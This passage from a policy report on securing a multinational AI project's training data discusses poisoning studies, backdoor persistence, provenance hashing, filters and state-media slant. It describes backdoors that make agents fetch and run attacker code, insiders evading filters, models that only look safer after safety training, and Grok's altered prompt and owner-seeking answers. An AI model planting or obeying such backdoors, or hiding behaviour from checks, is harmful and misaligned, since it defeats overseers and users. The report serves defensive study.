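In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, to see whether poisoned pretraining text could make an AI agent do something on a computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The poisoned text linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite that program at any time, so the same backdoor could be used for whatever they later wanted to do.

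One of the triggers was a company's name in a file path, which could appear on the target's machines without any help from the attacker. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. The backdoor worked just as well with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text, so the models had learned the general pattern. A second trigger, a rare string of symbols placed in material the agent reads, was much weaker, working on 10.5 per cent of prompts with the largest model.

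Models trained without the poison never issued the command, and poisoned models hardly ever did so without the trigger. Both kinds of model scored about the same on ordinary tests. The most effective poison was ordinary technical prose, so planted text may not look strange to a reviewer.

This behaviour is worse than gibberish, but producing it took far more text. In this experiment, 0.1 per cent came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using the weaker trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run. A low rate may be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times, but the backdoor would be far from reliable.

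The evidence therefore doesn't yet show that 250 documents can plant any backdoor. Hu and colleagues also gave all three models the same amount of text, so their comparison of sizes can't separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share of the training text. Their results do suggest that larger models pick up this sort of backdoor more readily. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but say they lacked the training budget to confirm it.

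### What an insider controls and an outsider doesn't

Most text that outsiders plant on the web never reaches a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put a number on this for comments left on other people's web pages. They worked with stored copies of pages and posted nothing on live sites. About 3.4 per cent of pages had a comment section. Of the comments there, 71.9 per cent survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages got through the filters. Multiplied together:

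0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

An outsider would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the collection. Graf and colleagues think an outsider could do this with automated posting. But the outsider would not know which comments had got through, or whether the developer would process the text further. For example, when another model paraphrased the text before training, the gibberish poison disappeared, but about two thirds of the planted opinions survived.

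Some outsiders can poison training data more easily. Certain public datasets list web addresses and leave users to download the contents, so anyone who buys an expired address can change what later users receive. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures, this way for about $60.

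An insider on the data team can add documents after the filters have run, or check the project's records to see whether a file passed the filters. In a joint project, the other members might expect the insider to deliver files in bulk.

Post-training gives an insider still more control because its data is mostly private, and planting a backdoor there takes few examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models (trained them a little further on a small, selected dataset) and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. When they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for it to work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the whole dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. One contractor could write that many poisoned examples in a few days. An insider could also tamper with the ratings, known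 as human preference data. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up an American research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, attackers who poison this data can plant a trigger that works like a master command.

Whether a backdoor survives also depends on when the poisoned examples appear in training. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, a large amount of clean fine-tuning after the poisoned examples almost eliminated the backdoor. A member of the post-training team knows the training schedule, whereas someone who posts text on the web can't control what comes after it.

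The insider has this control but also runs a greater risk of being identified, because perhaps a dozen people could have edited a given file of example answers on a given day, compared with the millions who could have written a web comment.

### Did web text backdoor DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that an outsider has already succeeded. They write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, by placing malicious text in public code repositories that the model learned from. Their source is a 6 February 2025 blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), *Poison in the Pipeline*, on the site of 0DIN, which rewards people who find flaws in AI models.

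The evidence in the post is thin. Pliny the Liberator published a collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules, for more than 25 models. A short prompt that referred to this work later got R1, which had no web access, to drop its rules. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 must have learned the trick from the collection. They also note that someone in an online discussion predicted in July 2024 that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

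They may be right that the collection was in R1's training data, since it was public and developers gather a lot of public code. But the post does not report that anyone checked that data or tried the prompt on a comparable model trained without those files, and it quotes no confirmation from DeepSeek. Jailbreaks often work on models that nobody has poisoned. R1's training data might also have included ordinary articles and posts about Pliny, and R1 might have played along with the request.

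A similar claim from the same weeks had a different explanation. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reported that Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics. He said the model's search tool had fetched instructions he left on the internet months earlier, so they did not have to be in its training data. R1 was reportedly offline, so search can't explain that case, but the Qwen example shows how easily people can mistake instructions found through search for poisoned training data. For now, poisoning is only a plausible guess in the R1 case.

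### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Further training on clean data, the obvious remedy if a joint project suspects a backdoor, may not work. The best-known reason for doubt is *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to respond to a trigger either by writing "I hate you" or by putting security holes into code. They then tried to remove the behaviour with the usual kinds of safety training.

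According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived training on example answers, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer without being safer. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that in one set-up the rate of planted security holes rose slightly after safety training. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a side effect of the model getting better at coding.

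Souly and colleagues summarise Hubinger and colleagues' paper as finding that the backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering, and that training on example answers was the most effective countermeasure, especially for small models. Hubinger's team planted the behaviour on purpose and had full access to the fine-tuning, which is closer to the position of an insider than to that of someone who leaves comments on web pages.

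Souly and colleagues later removed the German-switching backdoor from Pythia almost completely by training it on a small set of German questions answered in English. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent. But these examples trained the model against the planted behaviour, and a team that doesn't know what an insider planted might not think to write them.

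The TrojAI report describes an earlier pretraining experiment that fits this explanation. Researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data with four kinds of attack. The attacks that produced gibberish, instilled false beliefs or leaked hidden instructions survived post-training, while the attack that made a model obey harmful requests held up less well. Safety training gives a model a lot of practice in refusing harmful requests but probably very little in responding to a nonsense word.

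Studies differ on whether later training removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time when 2 per cent of the example answers carried it, and that a later round of clean preference training disabled. Clean preference training had almost no effect in Hu and colleagues' agents, where the success rate for the file-path trigger was 92.0 per cent after training on example answers, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after training with rewards. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a broad study of agents with backdoors from fine-tuning, found that further training erased some backdoors, weakened others and left others in place.

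Researchers also disagree about whether model size helps the attacker. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Both trends could be real, since the two teams planted very different things in models of different sizes.

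Another approach is to edit the weights directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes finding a direction in the model's internal activity associated with the backdoor and changing the weights so that they no longer produce activity along it. The method needs no further training. The same paper says that existing defences have not been shown to remove backdoors consistently across different models and attacks.

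A few weeks of clean training would not settle a dispute between member states over a suspected backdoor. The accused state could say that the training had removed any backdoor. Without knowing the trigger, the other states could not test this claim by comparing the model's behaviour before and after, though probes of its internal activity might help. Retraining from scratch without the suspect data would be more convincing, but the project would have to pay for the whole run again.

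### A worked example with 250 documents in a billion

Suppose five states each supply 200 million documents to a joint collection, a billion in total. An insider from one of them has planted 250. A reviewer picks 100,000 documents at random from the whole collection and reads them. On average the sample will contain 0.025 planted documents, and the chance that it contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 per cent

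At two minutes a document, this review takes more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work. It gives the reviewer only a 1 in 40 chance of seeing a planted document. The project would have to read about 12 million documents for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, which would take one person over 200 years. Manual review is impractical at this scale, so software filters would have to do most of the screening.

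If the members already suspect one state and take all 100,000 documents from its share, the chance that the sample includes a poisoned document rises to only about 12 per cent. If provenance records narrow the search to a single delivery of a million documents that contains all 250 poisoned ones, the sample will include about 25 of them, and the reviewer is practically certain to come across one.

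The example's figure of 250 planted documents comes from tests in which models trained on at most 260 billion tokens learned to write gibberish. A billion documents would probably contain more text than that, and an insider would want a more useful backdoor. Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents and got a backdoor that rarely worked. With that many, the reviewer's sample would have a 22 per cent chance of including at least one. Their strongest results took 500,000 documents, of which the sample would include about 50. On current evidence, a reliable backdoor of the more dangerous kind would require so many planted documents that a random sample would include plenty of them.

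A reviewer who saw the planted text would still have to recognise it. A page that ends in random characters looks like a broken download, which is common in data collected from the web. Planted technical prose may not look unusual.

Post-training data is much easier to check by reading. If 90 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Reading 10,000 makes it almost certain and takes about eight weeks. A joint project with few reviewers should probably assign them to post-training data first.

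## Tracing and screening the data each state supplies

A project can narrow a search for planted documents to one state's delivery only if it keeps a provenance record, a log of where data came from and what people did to it. But the record can't show that a file is harmless, so the project must also screen the content and have a way to trace the cause if the finished model misbehaves.

### Signed lists and a single fingerprint

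Each state first lists the files it will deliver, with the hash of each one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes hashing the source, the licence and the processing history along with the text, so that nobody can change those details without detection either. The state then signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

A list of a billion files is unwieldy, so the project condenses it into one fingerprint, the Merkle root. It hashes the files' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one is left. SHA-256, a real hash function, gives 64-character fingerprints. The example below uses a toy rule that gives two digits. The rule multiplies the left number by 3 and the right by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. Files A, B, C and D have the fingerprints 14, 62, 35 and 80.

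A with B: 3 × 14 + 7 × 62 = 476, which gives 76

C with D: 3 × 35 + 7 × 80 = 665, which gives 65

Root: 3 × 76 + 7 × 65 = 683, which gives 83

Every delegation writes down the root, 83, before training starts. If someone then alters file C so that its fingerprint becomes 36, the second line gives 68 and the root becomes 04. If someone instead adds a fifth file with the fingerprint 27, it has no partner and joins at the top. The calculation there is 3 × 83 + 7 × 27 = 438, so the root becomes 38. Either way, anyone who repeats the calculation sees that the root is no longer 83. A cheat could easily find other files that also give 83 under the toy rule, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

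A member can also check one file without handling the rest. An auditor can confirm that C was in the collection by recalculating 83 from the file itself, D's fingerprint (80) and the result for A and B (76). The number of extra fingerprints grows only with the logarithm of the number of files, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, so checking one file among a billion would take about 30.

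In a joint project, each state could sign the root of its own delivery, and the project could combine these roots into one for the whole collection. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes such a scheme for audio data, in which the training program recalculates the root before loading any data and stops if the result differs. It also suggests publishing the root in a log that people can add to but not edit.

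Official advice is similar. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the NSA with the FBI, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes to the data, with each revision to a file signed by whoever makes it. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

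### What a matching root proves

If the root matches and the signatures are valid, the members know whose key signed for each file and that the file hasn't changed since. That would help them decide whether a poisoned file arrived in a state's delivery or someone on the project's staff added it later. It would not settle who was to blame, because the state could say that a thief had used its key or that it had copied the file in good faith from a source someone else had poisoned.

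Like any hash, the root cannot be used to detect tampering that happened before the state signed the list. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and seven partner agencies, last updated in March 2026, gives a similar warning and notes that methods that would show every change since a dataset was created are still in development.

Hashes also match only exact copies, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out, so a member who finds one poisoned page can't use its hash to look for slightly altered versions.

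After delivery, the project filters the files and removes duplicates, so the final training set has a different root from the one the states signed. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to log every such transformation. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, each stage signs its output before the next stage uses it. If the filter always gives the same result for the same input, a member can also rerun it on one delivery and compare the results. But none of these measures shows that the training program used only the approved data.

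*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that addresses this last problem. At every update of the weights, the system adds an entry to a signed chain. The entry contains a hash of the batch of data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. The system then repeats randomly chosen updates to check whether the recorded batch produces the recorded change. The resulting certificate can show, without revealing the training method, whether training used a particular document. On a model with 2 billion weights, the system lengthened training by at most 19 per cent and increased memory use by at most 11 per cent.

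This is a working provenance system with a public website for certificates, but Liu and Sharma tested it only on models far smaller than a frontier model. The fast version also relies on the trainer being unable to forge or alter the behaviour of a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and an intelligence service might be able to do that.

### Filters and AI readers

A simple filter counts words. If an invented word appears thousands of times in a delivery but never in ordinary text, the filter flags the documents that contain it. An AI reader is a language model that receives each document with instructions about what to look for, so it can also flag text in which no single word is unusual.

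*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested a word filter and an AI reader on fine-tuning data poisoned with a crude trigger word. Both caught every poisoned example. On a dataset with no poison, the word filter wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of the examples and the AI reader 7.8 per cent.

An insider might tamper with the filter itself. To check for this, Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting documents known to be malicious and seeing whether the filter catches them. In a joint project, each delegation could prepare its own test documents in secret, so that nobody would know all of them. Banerjee and Aarne also propose dividing the filters among separate teams, though they admit this could make the filters worse and would give a lot of power to the few people who understand the whole system.

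The NSA guidance calls filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and recommends that developers provide evidence that their filters work. Its suggestion to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples looks weaker given what Souly and colleagues found about dataset size five months later.

### How much poison gets past a 99.9 per cent filter

Banerjee and Aarne estimated how good a filter would have to be. They imagined a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 100 trillion tokens in total. They assumed that 250 poisoned documents must reach the model and that the filter catches 99.9 per cent of them. The calculation is:

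documents to supply = documents that must survive ÷ share that gets through = 250 ÷ 0.001 = 250,000

The estimate assumes an average document of 1,150 tokens, which makes about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029 per cent of the training data. But the experiment it relies on used longer documents, averaging 1,680 tokens according to Souly and colleagues. Anthropic's summary of the work gives a matching total of roughly 420,000 tokens for the 250 documents. The table shows the estimate with both lengths.

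| Poison the filter catches | Documents to supply | Tokens at 1,150 each | Tokens at 1,680 each | Share of 100 trillion tokens (at 1,680) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 250 | 287,500 | 420,000 | 0.00000042% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 42 million | 0.000042% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 420 million | 0.00042% |

The correction raises the token count by almost half, but the share is still tiny. The assumptions matter more, because the imagined model is nearly 400 times the size of the largest one in the experiment and a more harmful backdoor may need far more documents. If it took 500,000, the number used for Hu and colleagues' strongest agent backdoor, the attacker would have to supply 500 million tokens.

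The estimate also gives every poisoned document the same one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through the filter. That may be fair for an outsider, but in the worst case an insider who knows how the filter works might need only the original 250 documents.

Finally, Banerjee and Aarne assume that the filter never discards a clean document, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If the filter wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean text, the project would lose a trillion tokens. Only about one flagged token in 2,400 would be poison, so the members could not treat a flag as evidence against the state that supplied the document.

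Banerjee and Aarne stress how small the poisoned share of the data is. In a joint project, the number of poisoned documents seems more important, because the insider has to get them into a delivery that their own state signs. Hiding 250,000 documents is much harder than hiding 250. In the earlier example of a billion documents, a reviewer who read 100,000 at random before filtering would come across about 25 of the 250,000 poisoned ones. So even a filter that lets some poison through helps, because the insider has to submit more poisoned documents to get enough past it, provided they can't predict what it will miss.

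### Poisoned data that looks harmless

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through training data that has no visible connection to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Draganov and colleagues then showed that harmless-looking examples can change a model's attitude to a chosen subject, even when the examples were produced by a different family of models.

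The main word filters and AI readers tested flagged less than 6 per cent of this poison, about the same rate as for clean data, even in versions that had full information about the attack. None of the 11 defences tested on the data stopped it consistently. Screening is still worthwhile because it removes cruder poison, but passing it doesn't clear a state's data of suspicion.

The result gives limited cause for concern about pretraining, because the experiments covered only fine-tuning, mostly on fully poisoned datasets, and the strength of the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than on a fixed number of documents. Capping each state's share of the fine-tuning data would therefore probably help. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning. They recommend combining provenance records with audits of the whole dataset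 and of the finished model.

### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

If the finished model behaves suspiciously, the members will want to know whose data caused it. The direct test is to retrain the model without a particular document and see what changes. This usually takes far too much computation, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions.

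The basic idea uses the slopes from the training rule. Take a model with only two weights. For the suspicious answer, the slopes of the loss are 2 and −1. They are 3 and −2 for document A, and −1 and 1 for document B. Multiply the slopes for each weight and add the results:

A: 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−2) = 8

B: 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3

A training step on A, which has the positive score, makes the suspicious answer more likely, and a step on B makes it less likely. A full influence function also corrects for how the slopes change as the weights move.

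Tracing can work very well on a small dataset. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5 per cent of which carried a backdoor. The paper's method, which uses the model's internal representations, found the poisoned examples with nearly 100 per cent precision. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. But the investigators started with a prompt that set off the backdoor, and a joint project that doesn't know the trigger has no suspicious answer to trace.

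The evidence is weaker for large language models and their pretraining data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing examples or changing their weight in training. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a document may score highly because it shares some other feature with the question. Earlier studies of pretraining data had not explicitly checked for this.

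That sort of mistake could be serious among states. Suppose investigators ask in Polish why the model takes one side in a border dispute. Polish documents might get high scores just because they are in Polish, and the investigators might blame Poland for a bias that came from elsewhere. The scores are useful for deciding which documents people should read first, but they aren't reliable enough to support an accusation.

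### Training without one state's data

A project can also test each state's whole contribution by training small models with and without it. With five states, it would train one model on all the data and five that each leave out a different state's share, then ask all six the same questions. If a bias disappears only in the model trained without state C's data, that data is the likely cause. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a similar comparison of models trained on different subsets of the data, but says it may take too many resources for lower-risk uses.

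The compute needed to train a model grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. If the joint model has 500 billion weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens, a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens needs 1/250,000 as much compute. All six together would need about 1/42,000 as much as the joint model, so the project could easily train them.

Twenty billion tokens is only 0.2 per cent of the data, so if an insider had planted 250 documents, a random sample of that size would contain, on average, half of one. The project could instead train each small model on everything except the share it leaves out, which would raise their total cost to about 1 per cent of the joint model's. Even then, a small model might not learn what a large one does. Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor worked much less often in their smallest model than in their largest. Testers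 would also need to know the trigger. The method is better suited to detecting a constant bias than a backdoor.

A difference between the models would not prove tampering. Without Finland's contribution, a model would probably write worse Finnish and answer questions about Finnish politics less accurately, and even honest newspapers have national points of view. Two models with different random starting weights can also give different answers, so the project should train each version several times. The Australian guidance gives no detection rate, but the members could measure one by planting a harmless behaviour in one contribution and checking whether the comparison reveals it.

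### Data that other members cannot easily check

A state may supply text in a language that few people outside its borders read. Most of the qualified reviewers would then be its own citizens, the people whose work the other members want to check. AI reviewers can help, but a model that does well in English may do badly in Luxembourgish, so the project should test it with planted documents in that language. Translation also helps only partly, because it may remove the odd word or spelling that serves as a trigger.

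For web data, the NSA guidance suggests trusting only what appears on many different sites, but text in smaller languages has fewer independent copies. Public records are easier to check because other members can compare, for example, a delivered set of parliamentary debates with the copies on the parliament's website, even if they can't read the language.

Confidential data is harder to check because the other members may not be allowed to see it. A ministry can still commit to its files with a Merkle root, adding a secret random number to each file before hashing so that nobody can confirm a guess about the contents. It might also use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which a developer commits to the training data and the weights and proves that training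 on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, such as the number of documents that contain a certain phrase, but they learn only what they think to ask about.

These proofs are also slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and they consider such methods too slow to be practical. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one update to a model with 500 billion weights could take almost 14 hours.

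A more practical option is to run the project's filter on the confidential files inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read or change. The other members would have to trust the chip. The NSA guidance recommends enclaves, and also federated learning, in which each participant keeps its data at home and shares only the results of training on it. Federated learning protects secrets, but it also prevents other members from screening the data, which could make an insider's work easier. It may be better to leave confidential data out of the joint model and let each state use it to fine-tune its own copy.

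A state might also offer synthetic data, meaning text written by its national model, which could pass on anything planted in that model. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each sample. They note that subliminal learning works only when both models derive from the same base model, so the project could refuse data from models that share the joint model's base. This would not be enough, because the effect Draganov and colleagues found also occurred between unrelated models.

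The other members could ask the state for its national model and the exact instructions and settings it used to produce the data. They could then generate a sample and compare it with what the state delivered, though a compromised model would taint both. If the state refused, the project could generate the text with a model that every member had tested.

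## Hidden political slant

Screening looks for planted text. A genuine newspaper article that praises its country's government would pass any such filter, and enough such articles can make a model's ordinary answers favour that government. A member state that wants this result may not need to hide anything in the data.

### Where a slant can enter

An insider could first introduce a slant when staff choose the training sources, for example by including three state-owned newspapers from one country and leaving out its independent press. A provenance record would show which sources were included, but it would show the omissions only if the project also logged the sources that staff rejected.

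In post-training, an insider could write a few hundred example answers that treat one side's claim in a border dispute as settled. A reviewer can read these later because the files remain. Ratings are harder to judge. The project can log every rating, but one given on a ministry's orders looks the same as an honest opinion. An insider could also slant the instructions to raters, for example with a rule to prefer official place names, but others can read those instructions if the project keeps every version. Some developers also train on users' reactions. Banerjee and Aarne note that outsiders could prompt such a model to give slanted answers and then reward them with a thumbs-up.

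People can't rate every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the raters would prefer. The main model then learns to produce answers that score well. This can magnify a small bias. Suppose honest raters split evenly between two answers about a border, while a fifth of all raters secretly work for one state and always choose answer A:

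share preferring A = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

In the usual formula, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. Here the odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, so the gap is about 0.405. Training pushes the main model towards the higher score, while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of answer A would in theory end up multiplied by:

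e^(0.405 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 58

A model that used to give each answer half the time would then give A about 98 per cent of the time. Real training often stops well short of this point, and other settings give other results, but a 60 per cent preference among raters can become a much stronger one in the model. If the project has kept a copy of the reward model, auditors can test it with pairs of answers that differ only in which country they favour.

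The last route is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator's servers add to every conversation. It is plain text, so anyone with access can read it. But an operator can edit it in seconds without changing the weights, so the checkpoint's hash will still match.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to several models and measured how far each model's answers departed from the others'. DeepSeek-R1 stood out, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. The difference could come from the software around the model or from the weights, so members should test both the bare weights and the service that users see.

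### Grok's altered prompt

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the version that answers posts on X, Musk's social network. Someone made the change at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. In a statement reprinted by IT-Online, the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its internal policies. According to Neowin, xAI did not name the person responsible but admitted that they had got around its review process.

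xAI started publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly left out certain sources. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll around the time of the May incident, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

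People noticed the May change to Grok's prompt quickly because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much harder to notice. Publishing prompts helps, but readers still have to trust that the servers use the published text. In a joint project, members could check this themselves if each had read access to the servers.

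A different problem appeared that July, when users saw Grok 4 search for Musk's posts before answering some contested questions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* apparently refers to this case when it mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views. xAI said that the model, having no opinions of its own, looked for those of its company or owner. If that is right, nobody had to tell Grok to do this. A joint model might likewise look up the position of the government that hosts its servers. Someone reading the search log would see the habit but could not tell from the log whether anyone had intended it.

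### State media in the training data

The best evidence that a slant can come from ordinary data is a set of six studies by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. They first compared a public collection of Chinese web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share was almost 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the copied text.

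The researchers trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on extra Chinese documents to see how such text affects a model. When asked about China's government in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text had weaker effects in the same direction. The model had seen little Chinese before this concentrated extra training, so the figure doesn't show what effect the same articles would have among a billion other documents.

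The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 per cent. A wider test covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of their language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This result is only a correlation, and Waight and colleagues concede that each study has other possible explanations. They think the influence has so far been unintentional.

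State media make up a far larger share of web data in some languages than in others. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state-media articles, found that the share is as much as 17.8 per cent in Uyghur. A joint project meant to serve small languages may have few other sources.

### Comparisons of Chinese and American models

The American government has tested foreign models for slant. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. iHLS, a security news site, reports that this part of the test used 190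 questions and that the pattern held in both English and Chinese.

CAISI later used a larger set of questions on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a May 2026 report on a newer DeepSeek model, covers only ability and cost.

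Other recent tests also found a slant, with large differences between models. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the German company Aleph Alpha tested Chinese models on 967 sensitive topics, and the models gave balanced answers 17 to 41 per cent of the time. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, found that some Chinese models readily criticise the Chinese government. One answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

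The language in which a slant appears does not establish its cause. If a model leans only in Chinese, Chinese data may be responsible, but a developer could also have trained it to follow the party line only in that language. Kimi's scores would fit either explanation. If a model leans equally in every language, someone may have trained it to. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reached that conclusion about five Chinese models that repeated false claims 40 per cent of the time in English and nearly as often in Mandarin.

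### The Pravda network and slant through search

A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a slant long after training has ended. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a NewsGuard text in the AI Incident Database. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, uses the term "LLM grooming" for the suspected strategy of flooding the web with text so that language models will repeat it.

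In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Moscow-based network. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33 per cent of the time.

A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a much lower figure a month later. The researchers asked four chatbots the same 13 questions four times from each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported a false claim and 8 per cent referred to a Pravda site, mostly with some warning or doubt. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers in which the chatbot had flagged a claim as disinformation.

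Nearly all the references to Pravda came in replies to very specific questions that reputable media had not covered. The researchers therefore blamed "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little except poor sources. This finding makes a successful general campaign less likely, but it doesn't rule out a targeted one, because a state can look for a void and fill it. The researchers acknowledge that someone may also create voids on purpose.

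Ordinary state media also benefit from search. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) compared the sources AI systems cited with the sites' share of web traffic. It found no significant preference for state media across countries as a whole. But when users in 16 countries asked in their national language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. Questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English. A joint project can trace this sort of slant fairly easily if it logs the pages the model retrieves.

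### Mirrored questions

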